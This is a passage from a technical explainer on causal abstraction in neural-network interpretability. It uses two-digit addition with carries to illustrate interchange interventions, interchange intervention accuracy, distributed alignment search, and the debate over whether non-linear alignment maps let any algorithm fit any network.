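This edit changes both neurons to values that depend on the tens sum as well as the carry, so it is not an intervention in the basic sense of setting a variable to a constant. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such edits, as long as they behave like ordinary interventions in two ways. Edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later edit to a variable must override an earlier one. Setting the tens digit of a number to 3, whatever its other digits are, meets both conditions. Flipping a bit does not meet the second condition, because flipping it again restores the original value.

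*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network that needed this extension. Given two pairs of objects, the network had to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the two checks, but they found variables for both after rotating one hidden layer. They learned the rotation with distributed alignment search.

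### Swapping the carry in a language model

To test a language model for the carry, a researcher chooses a layer, a token position and an alignment map, and then

1. runs the model on 18 + 11 and saves the activation at that place;
2. runs it on 27 + 64 as far as the same place;
3. replaces the carry's coordinates with those from 18 + 11 and converts the activation back;
4. lets the remaining layers run and reads the answer.

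The schoolbook algorithm predicts 81. If the model still answers 91, the swapped coordinates either don't hold the carry or have no effect from that layer on. An answer of 89 suggests that the coordinates hold the whole ones sum, and 29 suggests that they hold everything the model needs for its answer.

A probe can't separate these cases. In the smaller network above, a linear probe can predict the carry perfectly from $n_5$, but swapping the same neuron gives 89 instead of 81. The swap tests both whether the coordinates vary with the carry in the source and whether they affect the answer as a carry should. Geiger and colleagues show how to combine the two methods by turning a linear probe into an alignment map. The directions that the probe reads become the concept's coordinates, and perpendicular directions fill the rest of the space.

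A swap at one place doesn't test how the model computed the carry. A model that looked it up in a table of digit pairs would pass, as would one that added the digits first. Testing the earlier step requires swapping the ones sum too.

### Scoring many swaps

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output after the swap is what the algorithm predicts. For a set $P$ of pairs,

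$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,\,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{C \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{C \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big],$$

where $N_{C \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ with the carry from $s$, $H_{C \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Here are eight invented results:

| Base | Source | Carry (base → source) | Algorithm | Network | Match |
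|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 | yes |
| 35 + 48 | 52 + 24 | 1 → 0 | 73 | 83 | no |
| 41 + 32 | 19 + 36 | 0 → 1 | 83 | 83 | yes |
| 22 + 15 | 58 + 27 | 0 → 1 | 47 | 85 | no |
| 46 + 37 | 29 + 13 | 1 → 1 | 83 | 83 | yes |
| 51 + 26 | 33 + 44 | 0 → 0 | 77 | 77 | yes |
| 68 + 19 | 75 + 16 | 1 → 1 | 87 | 87 | yes |
| 14 + 62 | 40 + 35 | 0 → 0 | 76 | 76 | yes |

The accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. But the carry stays the same in the last four rows, so a swap that did nothing would match there and score 50% overall. Of the four rows where the carry changes, the network matches in only two. In one failure its answer stays at 83, and in the other it gives the source's whole answer, 85.

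The choice of pairs therefore matters a lot, and, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. Half of the addition pairs in *MIB* are random. The other half always require the answer to change while much of the input stays the same, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. A swap that does nothing would fail on these pairs, but copying the entire activation would pass on this one, because the algorithm predicts 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. The random pairs are needed to catch this.

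If every base is its own source, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Otherwise the two can differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. With two variables to swap, there are 32 possible tests, and the network fails six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. The paper also uses the test for training, by adjusting a network until its outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

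Networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to get perfect scores, according to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so it can't distinguish a partly correct explanation from a wrong one. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version that depends on three choices: how often to test each intervention, how to measure the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, and how to summarise the distances in one number. IIA scores each result as right or wrong and averages the scores. An earlier proposal by Beckers and co-authors uses the largest distance. This may be the better choice where safety is at stake, because an algorithm that correctly predicts the results of 99% of swaps could still fail on the inputs that matter.

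An average also doesn't show where the failures are. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results for individual pairs to separate the inputs on which the algorithm describes the network well from those on which it doesn't. For addition, sums that just miss a carry would be an obvious place to look for failures, since Qwen3-4B made many of its errors there.

A network with a few systematic failures can also be described by more than one algorithm. For example, a network might add perfectly except that it never carries for 9 + 1. It exactly implements an algorithm with that exception built in, and approximately implements the schoolbook one. The algorithm with the exception predicts more of the network's answers, but we need the schoolbook algorithm to explain why we would call the exception a mistake.

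### Values the network actually produces

Interchange interventions insert only values that some input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that constructive abstraction requires the match to hold for all interchange interventions, including repeated ones in which the source run itself contains a swap. It doesn't require every possible activation to have a meaning. A stricter test that tried every possible value would include ones the network never reaches in normal use, such as (0, 1) in the six-neuron network, which doesn't correspond to any sensible value of the carry.

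This restriction keeps the test close to the network's normal operation, but a swap can still create a state that no input produces. After the carry swap, the network has a ones sum of 11 and a carry of 0. Each value is ordinary, but they never occur together normally because the ones sum determines the carry. The same will be true of any variable that is a function of others stored in the same activation. If a language model gives a strange answer after a swap, the model may have no carry variable, or its later layers may have received a combination of values that doesn't normally occur. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly warns that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself.

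An alignment can also fail before any swap. If the coordinates proposed for the carry hold only the last digit of the ones sum, they have the same value for sums of 1 and 11. Only 11 produces a carry, so no rule can compute the carry from those coordinates.

### One framework for several methods

Researchers had been altering activations and watching the output for some time, often without an explicit algorithm in mind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a separate line of work that began with a study of how gender bias passes through a transformer's layers. Geiger and colleagues show that the main methods are all special cases of causal abstraction. The table applies five of these methods to a network that adds 27 and 64 by carrying.

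| Method | What the researcher changes | Expected answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies the carry component from 18 + 11 | 81 | Whether the component has the carry's effect |
| Path patching | Sends the ones sum from 18 + 11 to the carry step only | 81 | Whether a particular connection has the effect |
| Ablation | Replaces the carry component with its average | A wrong answer | Whether the network needs the component |
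| Causal scrubbing | Copies the carry component from 38 + 25, which also carries | 91 | Whether anything else about the component matters |
| Steering | Adds a fixed vector that lowers the carry | 81 | Whether the direction controls the answer |

Geiger and colleagues use "activation patching" as another name for an interchange intervention, though other researchers also use it for edits that insert zeros or noise. In the simplest case, the algorithm is a chain from the input through one component to the output. If copying a component's activation from a run on 18 + 11 into another run changed the answer from 91 to 29, the whole effect of changing the question would pass through that component. But the experiment wouldn't show which variables the component holds.

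Path patching is useful when one component feeds several others. Suppose a network is adding 27 + 64, and one step uses the ones sum to compute the carry while another uses it to compute the last digit. Changing the ones sum from 11 to 9 for both steps gives 89. To change only the carry, the researcher first records what the carry step produces when it receives 9 and everything else stays the same. The researcher then inserts that output into a new run on 27 + 64, which gives 81.

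In an ablation, the matching algorithm has only an input, an output and a switch that records whether the component is intact. If we replace the carry in the six-neuron network with its average, 0.45, the output is 85.5. This shows that the network needs those neurons but doesn't show what they contribute. Amnesic probing has the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary, and interchange as a test of whether it is sufficient. However, a network with two copies of the carry might still work after losing one of them, and a successful interchange shows only that the component is enough to change the answer while the rest of the network works normally.

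Causal scrubbing, in its full form, replaces the values on every connection. Connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get values from random inputs, and the others get values from inputs that match the base on the relevant variable. If the network still performs well, the hypothesis has left out nothing important, though it may include unnecessary detail. Suppose the component holds only the carry, but the researcher believes it holds the ones sum. The replacement inputs will have the same ones sum as the base, and therefore the same carry, so the answer will stay at 91. Because the method never intervenes on the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues model it the same way they model an ablation.

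Steering gives the weakest evidence about how a network reasons. A fixed vector can push an activation along a direction in which its value is normally the same for every input. This may change the answer greatly, but the network can't be using that direction to tell one sum from another. An interchange intervention on that direction would have no effect, because the base and source inputs have the same value along it. A successful swap gives some control over a network, but control by steering doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction.

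### Is this what it means to implement an algorithm?

Philosophers have long argued about when a physical system carries out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the condition is far too easy to meet if the system only has to pass through states that we can pair with the steps of the computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts that correspond to those of the computation and affect each other in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard turn this reply into a definition, under which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted change of coordinates.

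The definition explains why matching answers aren't enough, and it handles the hand-built networks correctly if we allow only their neurons as coordinates. It can fail if a "permitted change" may use other coordinates. Suppose a system runs the earlier algorithm, with an unused carry $C$ and the answer $A = 10T + S$. We can describe it by $C$ and $R = A - 10C$ instead, so that the answer is $R + 10C$. For 27 + 64, $C$ is 1 and $R$ is 81. Setting $C$ to 0 while holding $R$ fixed changes the answer from 91 to 81, as the schoolbook algorithm predicts. In the original variables, however, this edit also subtracts 10 from $A$, so the carry appears to matter only because we changed the answer along with it.

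Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same problem and acknowledge that many people would deny that it implements the algorithm. Allowing only rotations would exclude the description in terms of $R$, but we would need a reason to think that rotations can reveal the variables networks store. Without any restriction, every network implements, under mild conditions, every algorithm that gives the same answers.

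They nevertheless accept the broad definition. Any description it permits gives reliable control over the system, which is one thing people want from a causal account. But they expect a good explanation to also predict what the system will do on new inputs and after further training. If a model decides whether a price lies between two others by comparing numbers, the same variables should work when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variations. In addition problems, coordinates for the carry that were found on "27 + 64" should likewise work on "twenty-seven plus sixty-four".

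This is a sensible demand, since it would expose an alignment map that only fits the sums used to find it. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the description in terms of $R$ works for every sum. It would be more revealing to damage only the part that computes $C$. The system would still add correctly, while a system that relied on the carry would start making mistakes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, to be supplemented by others. That reading seems safer, because a failed test is evidence against a particular algorithm and alignment, but how much a successful test shows depends on which changes of coordinates we allowed.

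## Finding where a network stores a variable

The carry swaps in the hand-built examples worked because we already knew the alignment map. In a trained network, we have to find it. Earlier work searched through groups of neurons one at a time, which misses any variable spread across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the map to make swaps succeed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the activations.

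### Learning a rotation

To look for the carry in a network that adds numbers, a researcher chooses a site (a layer and a token position) and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS starts with a random rotation as the alignment map and assigns the first $k$ rotated coordinates to the carry. It uses this map to make swaps on many pairs of inputs, compares each output with the answer the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answers more probable.

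Let $R$ be the matrix whose $k$ columns are the directions that the rotation turns into the first $k$ coordinates. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The swap then changes the base activation $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + R\,\big(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b\big),$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. Everything outside the chosen subspace keeps its value from the base. Training minimises

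$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p\big(y_{b,s} \mid b,\, h'\big),$$

where $y_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's answer to $b$ with the carry from $s$. Only $R$ changes during training, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

The earlier network with two mixed neurons, $h_1 = 0.8C - 0.6T$ and $h_2 = 0.6C + 0.8T$, is small enough to check by hand. With $k = 1$, choosing a rotation means choosing one direction, which we can describe by its angle from the $h_1$ axis. The table shows the network's outputs after swaps along four directions.

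| Angle | 27 + 64, carry from 18 + 11 | 41 + 32, carry from 19 + 36 |
|---|---|---|
| −17.6° | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| 0° | 96.6 | 78.2 |
| 36.9° | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| 45° | 70.2 | 79.4 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 81 | 83 |

The carry lies at 36.9°, and the swap there gives the right answer for both pairs. At −17.6°, the swap raises the carry by 2.5 and lowers the tens sum by 3.5, which happens to give the right answer for 27 + 64 but the wrong answer for the other pair.

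The number of dimensions, $k$, limits how much a swap can copy. A variable that lies on a circle needs at least two. If $k$ equals the size of the activation, the swap copies all of it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca and replaced the fixed $k$ with boundaries that training adjusts along with the rotation.

The effect of a swap depends on the layer and position where it is made. No direction holds the carry until the network has computed it, and changing the carry after the network has used it may have no effect. Researchers therefore usually train a new rotation for every candidate layer and position, which makes a full search slow.

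The input pairs determine what an intervention on the learned subspace must leave unchanged. RAVEL, a dataset that *MIB* includes, tests whether a method can separate facts about a city. If we copy the country variable from a prompt about Paris into a prompt about Vienna, the model should place Vienna in France but still give its language as German. Half of the test prompts are about the swapped fact and half are about another, so copying the whole activation cannot get a perfect score.

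### Two pairs of objects

The original experiments used the previous section's task with two pairs of objects, called hierarchical equality, in which the network must output whether $(a = b) = (c = d)$ is true. Each object was a random vector. The network had three hidden layers and answered correctly even for vectors that were not in its training data.

The researchers tested three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only $a = b$ as an intermediate step. The third passes on the identity of $a$ and does all the computation in the final step. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy that DAS reached at each layer. Guessing would score about 0.5.

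| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| $a = b$ only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of $a$ | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The network has computed both equalities by the end of its first layer. The decline in later layers is consistent with the network gradually merging them into a single answer, since a swap can't change one equality once only that answer remains. In layer 1, the best match using whole neurons reached 0.73. It makes sense that single neurons do badly here, since for two plain numbers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ is zero exactly when they are equal, but neither term can test equality alone.

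The subspace for $a = b$ could also score high if it stored $a$ and $b$ rather than their relation, because a swap would copy both objects and therefore the relation between them. To check this, the researchers trained another rotation inside the subspace to find the identity of $a$. It scored 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, the language model from the amnesic probing experiments. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word implies the other. But a rotation inside that subspace recovered the identity of the first sentence's word with an accuracy of 0.98. The subspace stored the two words, which later layers could compare,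 rather than the relation between them.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks. In small networks, it could not raise the score above chance, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input. A given score is therefore less impressive when DAS has a larger space to search.

### Which methods locate variables best

*MIB* compares DAS with methods that select from ready-made features. These features are the individual entries of an activation, its principal components (the directions of greatest variation), or the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A mask selects which features to swap and is trained to make the swaps succeed. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation.

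One task is multiple choice, and a prompt might state that a box is brown, list four colours labelled A to D, and ask for the letter of the box's colour. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the fourth choice is correct in the base prompt, and the choices in the source prompt are labelled P to S, with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, and swapping in its letter should make it answer Q.

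The benchmark also takes outside submissions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on two from one team, both of which add a non-linear step to DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other only through a fixed function, tanh. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in Llama 3.1 at each method's best layer.

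| Method | Answer position | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 68 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Dictionary entries, masked | 65 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Principal components, masked | 74 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Single entries, masked | 73 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | not tested | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small network | 94 | 89 | 78 | 79 |

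DAS beats every method that picks from ready-made features, which *MIB* acknowledges is not surprising because only DAS fits its directions to the algorithm. The poor result for dictionary entries is more informative. A mask trained the same way did at least as well with plain entries of the activation, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that dictionaries list a network's own variables. But the comparison covers only variables that someone had already thought of.

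The non-linear versions bring large gains for facts about cities, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The much simpler tanh version did about as well, which is reassuring. For the carry, the tanh version did no better than plain DAS, and the team submitted no result for the other non-linear version.

### Six months after August

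The most detailed recent use of DAS is the study by Feucht and colleagues, whose 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 were mentioned earlier. They asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August, and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For intervals no longer than one cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

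They then searched the last token position for three variables: the starting month, the interval and the resulting month. To test the starting month, they took it from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", which should make the model answer December. For months, weekdays and hours, swaps of the starting point and of the interval succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Swaps of the resulting month worked almost perfectly from then on, so the model combines the two inputs in this MLP.

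These results fit two algorithms equally well, because the starting month, interval and result are the same in both. The model could move six steps from August around a circle of 12 months, or it could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

To tell the algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between different tasks, using the subspaces that DAS had found for both outputs. Inserting the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February, as expected if it converts 14 to a month. Such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. In the other direction, inserting the activation from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum, if we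 include cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. The model also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March.

The swaps also helped explain mistakes. Llama gets some questions wrong when the interval is long, such as twenty months after October. For 63% of the questions it answered incorrectly, inserting the activation into an addition problem revealed the right sum (30 in this example). The model had often added correctly but then failed to turn the sum into a month.

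Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that involve adding, and they have not yet worked out how later layers convert a sum into a month.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* took a different route to a similar conclusion. DAS finds a subspace but leaves open how the values are arranged inside it. This paper proposed an exact arrangement, in which the activation for the number $a$ is

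$$h_a = M\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{P_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{P_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{P_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{P_4}\Big]^\top,$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a matrix $M$ fitted to the data. One straight line and one circle would make a helix, and here four circles share the line.

The researchers tested their formula, a helix made of circles and a straight line, on the model GPT-J. They changed the first number in a sum and replaced its activation with the formula's value for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine main principal components. Most of the gain came from the circles, since leaving out the straight line only reduced it to 6.83. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

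In both studies, the models compute sums using circles suited to counting in tens. GPT-J builds the sum across the MLPs of layers 14 to 18, while Llama seems to do most of the work in layer 18. The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers, since it did worse than the principal components when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x - a = 0$. In the study of months, the circles keep their periods of 2, 5 and 10 even when the answer belongs to a cycle of 12.

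### Hypotheses that hold for only some inputs

Many swaps score well above chance but far below perfect. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* examined such a case in GPT-2 small, which the researchers had trained to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. At each layer they searched for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

Up to layer 4, the three numbers could be swapped separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, no partial description was fully accurate, though $X + Y$ did better than the other two pairs, probably because a transformer reads from left to right and can combine $X$ and $Y$ before it reaches $Z$. The total scored perfectly at every layer, but this is weak evidence, because a subspace that carries everything the answer depends on will always pass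 this test.

The researchers concluded that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs, so they built combined algorithms whose steps also depend on the input. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to an algorithm with no intermediate steps, which is always accurate but explains nothing. Requiring higher accuracy leaves fewer inputs explained, but at every level of accuracy the combined algorithms explained more inputs than any single one did. Choosing among several algorithms gives more chances to fit by luck, so the assignment of inputs needs testing on new examples.

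The input-sorting method of Li and colleagues looks for such divisions without specifying them in advance. It links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already searched for fully linked groups among 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to test whether the division holds beyond the sample.

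The first test used a version of GPT-2 trained to compute $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$ for three true-or-false conditions. One site held $o_3$, but DAS seemed to find the final answer there, with an accuracy of about 0.78. This happened because "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false for almost all the inputs in the main group, which makes the answer equal to $o_3$. Repeating the procedure for "$o_1$ and $o_2$" uncovered its parts as well, which showed that the model computes the formula as written and not the equivalent $(o_1 \text{ or } o_3) \text{ and } (o_2 \text{ or } o_3)$.

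The method also works on a pretrained model. Gemma 2 2B was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs could be swapped in both directions, but the successes came mainly from the first three statements and the last one. When a classifier sorted new inputs by position, swaps within the group expected to work succeeded 90% of the time. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%.

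A subspace meant to hold a city's language in Llama 3.1 had an overall accuracy of 14.3%. Swaps among English-speaking cities or among Spanish-speaking ones worked about 98% of the time, but these swaps aren't supposed to change the language, so a subspace that held nothing about language could pass. High accuracy within a group is good evidence only if the variable takes different values within that group. Li and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a failure of the subspace, not a partial success.

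### Narrowing the search for sites

A full search with DAS trains a separate rotation for every site, variable and choice of $k$. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, cut the cost by first comparing what swaps do to the output. For each variable $i$ in the algorithm, they record how swapping it changes the answer over many pairs of inputs, which gives a list of effects $u_i$. They do the same for each candidate site $j$ in the network, which gives $v_j$. They then choose weights $\Pi_{ij} \geq 0$ that make

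$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, apart from a term that spreads the weights out. Each variable has a fixed total weight to distribute among the sites. This is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. A large $\Pi_{ij}$ means that swapping site $j$ has much the same effect as swapping variable $i$, so the search continues there.

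In one test, a recurrent network added two four-bit binary numbers, one column at a time from the right. The method correctly traced each of the three internal carries to the network's state just after it processed the column that produces that carry. Running DAS only on those states matched the full search's accuracy of 0.991 and took 15 seconds instead of 55. Carries can therefore be found in a network built to process the columns in order, although searches for them in large language models have mostly failed.

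On *MIB*'s multiple-choice task with Gemma 2 2B, the shortcut cut the running time from about 510 minutes to 25. Accuracy fell from 0.896 to 0.875, with nearly all of the loss on the answer's position. Without DAS, the best version of the method scored 0.861 in 68 minutes. A mask over principal components scored almost as high, 0.857, in 15 minutes, so the method is mainly useful for guiding DAS. The shortcut could also miss a layer that stores the variable along with much other information, because swapping the whole layer would then have effects very different from those of the variable.

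In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second neural network to find where a model stores a variable. The network takes the model's activations and a description such as "the country of a city", then selects the tokens and the subspace to swap. Given "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it selected the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris", and the swap made Llama 3 8B answer "France". A single network trained on every kind of entity in the RAVEL benchmark outperformed previous methods on it. Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful network could insert information into the model instead of finding what is already there, so they designed its structure and training to limit that risk.

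### Where the hypothesis comes from

With all these methods, a researcher must first say what to look for. Even if the search succeeds, an algorithm that nobody thought of might fit better. A researcher who knew only the schoolbook method would never have searched for circles of period 5, and one who assumed that models count months in twelves might have stopped once DAS found the resulting month.

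The recursive search by Li and colleagues is a partial remedy, since it worked back from the final answer alone to the whole formula. But they already knew the formula and could recognise "$o_1$ and $o_2$" when it distinguished the groups. They describe the method as a structured search that still depends on someone choosing the task and a first hypothesis, and have tested it mainly on one-variable hypotheses.

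Language models can also propose hypotheses. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent observes how one component of a network behaves, then proposes a falsifiable hypothesis about what it does. The hypothesis must specify what the component computes, which tokens it works on and what it passes to later layers. If a test refutes the hypothesis, the agent must explain why it failed before proposing another. This could produce many more hypotheses than people would think of, although an agent trained on human writing may favour algorithms that people already know.

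*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) does not start from a proposed algorithm. It studies systems in which many low-level variables play similar roles, so that a small number of hidden factors can account for how they affect one another. For such systems, it proves that an existing method for inferring causes recovers a causal model over the hidden factors, and that this model is a causal abstraction of the original system. The paper suggests genes and biological neurons as natural applications. Even where its assumptions hold, someone still has to work out what each recovered factor represents.

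## How a network can pass the causal test without using the variable

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* compares this with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they were right, saying that a network carries out an algorithm would mean nothing, because a rock would carry it out too.

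The choice of mapping makes this possible. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$, as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the machine does.

Chalmers (1996) rejected the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He objected that nothing unites $r_1$ and $r_3$ except the wish to call them both A, and that the rule "if in A, go to B" has to hold even in cases that never arose. If a cloud had passed over, $r_2$ might not have followed $r_1$. Similarly, someone who had used this method to read 27 + 64 = 91 off the rock would not have got 29 from it if the numbers had been 18 and 11.

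Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that over a finite period any open system goes through the same series of states as a given program on a given run. That may matter for arguments about minds, but it doesn't help predict what a network will do with a new input. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* raises a different objection to Putnam: engineers decide which voltages in a chip count as a 1 before any program runs, whereas Putnam builds his mapping afterwards, from knowledge of the computation.

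An interchange intervention looks like the test Chalmers wanted, since it checks what the network would have output with a different carry. But the researcher still fits the alignment map after seeing how the network behaves, which restores some of the freedom Putnam had to choose a mapping that fits. Geiger and colleagues observe that philosophers had expected causal and counterfactual requirements to block arguments like Putnam's. These requirements don't block such arguments if the map can be any invertible function.

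### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
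5. The network solves the task.

If these assumptions hold, any algorithm that solves the same task as the network will pass every interchange test under some alignment map. The assumptions are fairly mild. The second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but real language models seem able to produce all of their tokens.

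For example, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers without ever computing a carry. Its activation still identifies which two numbers it is adding, so such a map can re-express each activation as a carry and a code number for the pair. Say 27 + 64 becomes (1, 5000). Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11 gives (0, 5000). No pair produces that combination, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation that makes the later layers output 81, such as a point right beside the activation for 40 + 41. If we do this for every pair, the network passes every test for a carry even though it never computes one, because all the information about carrying is in the map.

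To see whether training would find such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks, which are flexible and non-linear. They first tried the task of comparing two pairs of objects. Linear maps had found both equalities in the first layer but not in the third, while the non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in all three layers. The earlier evidence about where the network merges the equalities therefore depends on assuming the maps are linear. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80%.

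They also tested language models on indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave an apple to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Of the four Pythia models they tried, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. (They did somewhat worse on the two small models after training, perhaps because the activations of small models bunch together late in training.)

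These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A language model with random weights has no way to work out who received the apple, so the map must have learned one.

### The dilemma over linear maps

Allowing only linear maps makes the causal test harder to pass. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which began to improve around training step 3,000, while a map with eight non-linear layers scored almost perfectly from the start. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Restricting the test to linear maps may also miss variables that networks store in other ways, and there is growing evidence that some are stored that way. But if any map is allowed, researchers can find whatever they look for. Sutter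 and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be. They suspect that the linear results are closer to the truth, but say they cannot justify this formally.

The best reply is that a real variable should still work on inputs that weren't used to find it. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their learned maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues add that reversible networks with many layers failed to learn some of the maps.

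This reply exposes maps that have memorised their examples, but it can't rule out a map that has learned a general rule. A map that had learned to find the recipient in any sentence would handle new names perfectly, even on a network with random weights, so its success would not be evidence about how that network works. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would at least expose such a map, because it would do equally well on both.

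### A direction made from two others

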